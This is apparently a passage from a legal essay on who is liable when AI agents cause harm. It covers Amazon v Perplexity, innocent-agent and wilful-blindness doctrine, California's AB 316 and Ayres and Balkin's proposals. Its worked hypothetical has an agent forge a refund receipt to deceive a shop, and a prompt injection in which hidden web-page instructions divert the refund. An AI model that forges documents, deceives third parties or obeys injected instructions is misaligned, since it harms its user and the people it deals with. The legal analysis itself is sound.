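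On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear Amazon's case against Perplexity over AI shopping agents (Everything-PR, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, that Amazon had filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The district judge had already set a trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

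The two American cases involve different laws, and neither has reached a final judgment. They are compatible if what matters is who made the decision. Employers allegedly let Workday choose among candidates, while Perplexity's users decided to shop on Amazon. But an agent told to "find my sister a nice present" also makes choices, so this test won't always give a clear answer.

### Using an innocent agent to commit a crime

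According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing in Amazon's case, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Criminal courts can often avoid that question by looking at the intent of the person who used the agent.

People who commit a crime through someone who doesn't know what is going on are as guilty as if they had acted themselves. Lawyers call the unwitting person an innocent agent. In an English case from 1840, *R v Michael*, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the poison reached the baby in a way she hadn't planned. US federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it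 directly.

An AI agent is not a person, so it may not count as an innocent agent in the strict sense. This makes little difference, because a thief who trains a dog to snatch purses is guilty of theft without any special doctrine. Whether or not the AI counts as an innocent agent, prosecutors must prove that the human had the state of mind the crime requires.

Proving that a customer intended a forgery is easy if they typed "forge a receipt". A vaguer instruction, such as "Get the refund whatever it takes", is much harder to use as evidence because it could mean calling every day, complaining to a regulator or threatening a bad review. The mother in 1840 wanted her baby to die, but a customer who wants a refund may not want a forgery. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as earlier messages, or proof that the customer used the agent again because it had forged something for them before.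 For the same reason, the people who turned a dial towards profit in the die-roll experiments would be hard to convict.

### Wilful blindness and recklessness

A person can't always escape liability by deliberately avoiding the truth. Courts call this wilful blindness and treat it much like knowledge. In 1976 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had driven a car from Mexico with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He had noticed the compartment but said he didn't know what was in it. In 2011 the US Supreme Court said that wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

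Someone who strongly suspects that an agent has attached a forged receipt, and turns off the preview to avoid seeing it, could meet both requirements for willful blindness. Merely failing to check is not enough. The doctrine is harder to apply to the original instruction, because no forgery exists yet when the person gives it.

Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. It is enough for some crimes, such as many forms of manslaughter. A landlord who let an agent run a building's boiler, knowing it had ignored gas alarms, could be guilty of manslaughter if a tenant died, even if he wished no one harm. Fraud and forgery usually require an intent to cheat, though many American courts accept reckless indifference to the truth as evidence of it. A customer who has never seen an agent lie may be unaware of the risk and therefore not reckless.

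### California's AB 316

Claims for compensation don't usually depend on a guilty mind, but defendants might still try to blame the software. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers a private person who uses an agent as well as the company that made it. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

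AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Suppose a landlord's AI agent cancels a tenant's electricity by mistake and $600 worth of her insulin spoils in the fridge. If she sues him for negligence, she must still prove that he was careless, that his carelessness caused her loss, and how much she lost. To prove carelessness, she might show that he gave the agent access to every tenant's account and let it cancel contracts without asking him.

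The landlord can still argue that the harm was not foreseeable, or that someone else, such as the electricity company, was partly at fault. The foreseeability argument could bring back much of what AB 316 bans, because a defendant who can't say "the AI did it by itself" can still say "nobody could have predicted that the AI would do it". *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability just because the exact chain of events was novel or obscure. That seems right for the landlord too, who could see the general risk, as the man with the aggressive dog in the playground could.

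AB 316 may also have changed less than its supporters hoped. Air Canada lost its case without any such law, and a California court applying ordinary negligence rules would probably have rejected the same excuse. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* lists the state's labour federation among the bill's supporters and its Chamber of Commerce among the opponents.

### Judging AI by objective standards

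Many laws depend on intent, and Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin worry that people could escape these laws by using software that has no intentions. They propose that courts either presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or disregard intent and ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program took reasonable care. In their view, nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one, so a company that uses AI to manage clients' savings would owe them the same high standard of care as a human adviser.

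In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This requirement exists because people might otherwise be too afraid of lawsuits to speak about public affairs, a fear that software does not have. In Ayres and Balkin's view, a language model that invents a criminal record for a senator also has no knowledge or recklessness to prove, so the senator might have no claim. They would instead ask whether the developer had tested the model and installed reasonable safeguards.

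Human users' intent would still matter. A person who prompts a model to produce damaging claims about a public figure, whether true or not, would count as acting with malice. Someone who publishes a model's answers would have to take reasonable steps to check them.

Critics could reply that fear of lawsuits affects companies even if it doesn't affect software. A developer might make its model refuse to discuss any politician's record, and voters would lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin point out that a listener's interest doesn't protect a speaker who lies knowingly. But the demanding rule also protects honest mistakes, which their answer doesn't address.

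Gervais and Nay (2026) dispute the view that AI has no intentions that matter. In *The Phantom Agent*, they cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. They propose that courts weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person. Ayres and Balkin would also let courts attribute intentions to software, so the two proposals are closer than they seem. Under either one, a human or a company would pay.

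"Reasonable care" is also vague when the technology changes every few months. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest a list of precautions, such as filters that block copied text, that would protect a company from liability if it took them. A list gives companies certainty, but it can go out of date and leaves them little reason to do more. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey the law. If such agents become common, a court might consider it careless to sell an agent that forges documents on request.

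Ayres and Balkin's proposal is least convincing for crimes. The law normally makes careless people pay for the damage they cause, but imprisoning someone for fraud because a reasonable person would have supervised their AI agent better would be a large change. Their examples, defamation and copyright, mostly concern compensation.

### A forged receipt

Suppose Priya, who lives in California, buys a coffee machine for 400 dollars and wants to return it 45 days later. The shop gives refunds only within 30 days and only with a receipt, which she has lost. She tells her AI agent to "get the refund whatever it takes". The agent creates a picture of a receipt with a later purchase date and emails it to the shop. The shop takes back the machine and pays her 400 dollars, then discovers the forgery and spends 250 dollars investigating it.

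The answer is clearest under contract law. The shop agreed to the refund because of a false document about something that mattered, so it can cancel the agreement, return the machine and get its 400 dollars back. Even if Priya never saw the receipt, she can't keep the money, because the agent was acting on her behalf.

Liability for the 250 dollars is harder to decide. To win damages for deceit, the shop would normally have to prove that Priya knew the receipt was false or didn't care whether it was true. If a human assistant had forged it while doing the job she gave him, she would usually be liable for his fraud even if she was innocent. With an AI agent, there is no human fraudster whose liability could pass to her, and courts have not settled whether she would still be liable. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would supply the missing intent by treating the agent as if it had intended to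 deceive the shop.

The shop could claim negligence instead, and AB 316 would stop Priya from arguing in her defense that the agent acted autonomously. But courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. A claim against the agent's developer could fail for the same reason, even if tests had shown that the agent sometimes forged documents. Product liability seldom covers purely financial losses either.

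Whether Priya has committed a crime depends mostly on what she knew and wanted.

| What happened | Must Priya repay the 400 dollars? | Is she liable for deceit? | Is she guilty of a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She told the agent to forge a receipt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She saw the forgery and let the agent send it | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| She strongly suspected a forgery and avoided looking | Yes | Probably | Possibly, through wilful blindness |
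| She never imagined that the agent would forge anything | Yes | Uncertain | Probably not |
| A hijacker made the agent forge it, and she got the money | Almost certainly | Probably not | No |
| A hijacker made the agent forge it and took the money | Uncertain | Probably not | No |

In the fourth case, her position changes as soon as she learns of the forgery. If she then lies to the shop to keep the money, she commits a wrong of her own.

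If someone hijacked the agent, most of the blame would shift to the hijacker. Suppose the agent read a web page about refunds where a stranger had hidden instructions to forge a receipt and have the money paid into his account. The stranger would then be the person using an innocent agent to commit a crime, and Priya would be one of his victims. AB 316 would not prevent her from blaming him, because she would be citing his fault, not the AI's autonomy.

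She might still have to compensate the shop. Her agent's digital signature would be valid, and the shop could argue that she chose to send out an agent that strangers could manipulate. She could answer that the message wasn't hers, and that the shop was careless to pay a stranger's account based on an emailed picture. A court would probably consider whether she had ignored warnings or given the agent more access than it needed, but there is little case law to help predict the result.

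Priya would also have to show that the hijacking happened. The best evidence would be a full log of the agent's work, including the text of every page it read. If the agent's developer had deleted the log, or had never recorded the hidden text, a court might not be able to tell an innocent customer from one who wanted the forgery and later made up the hijacking.
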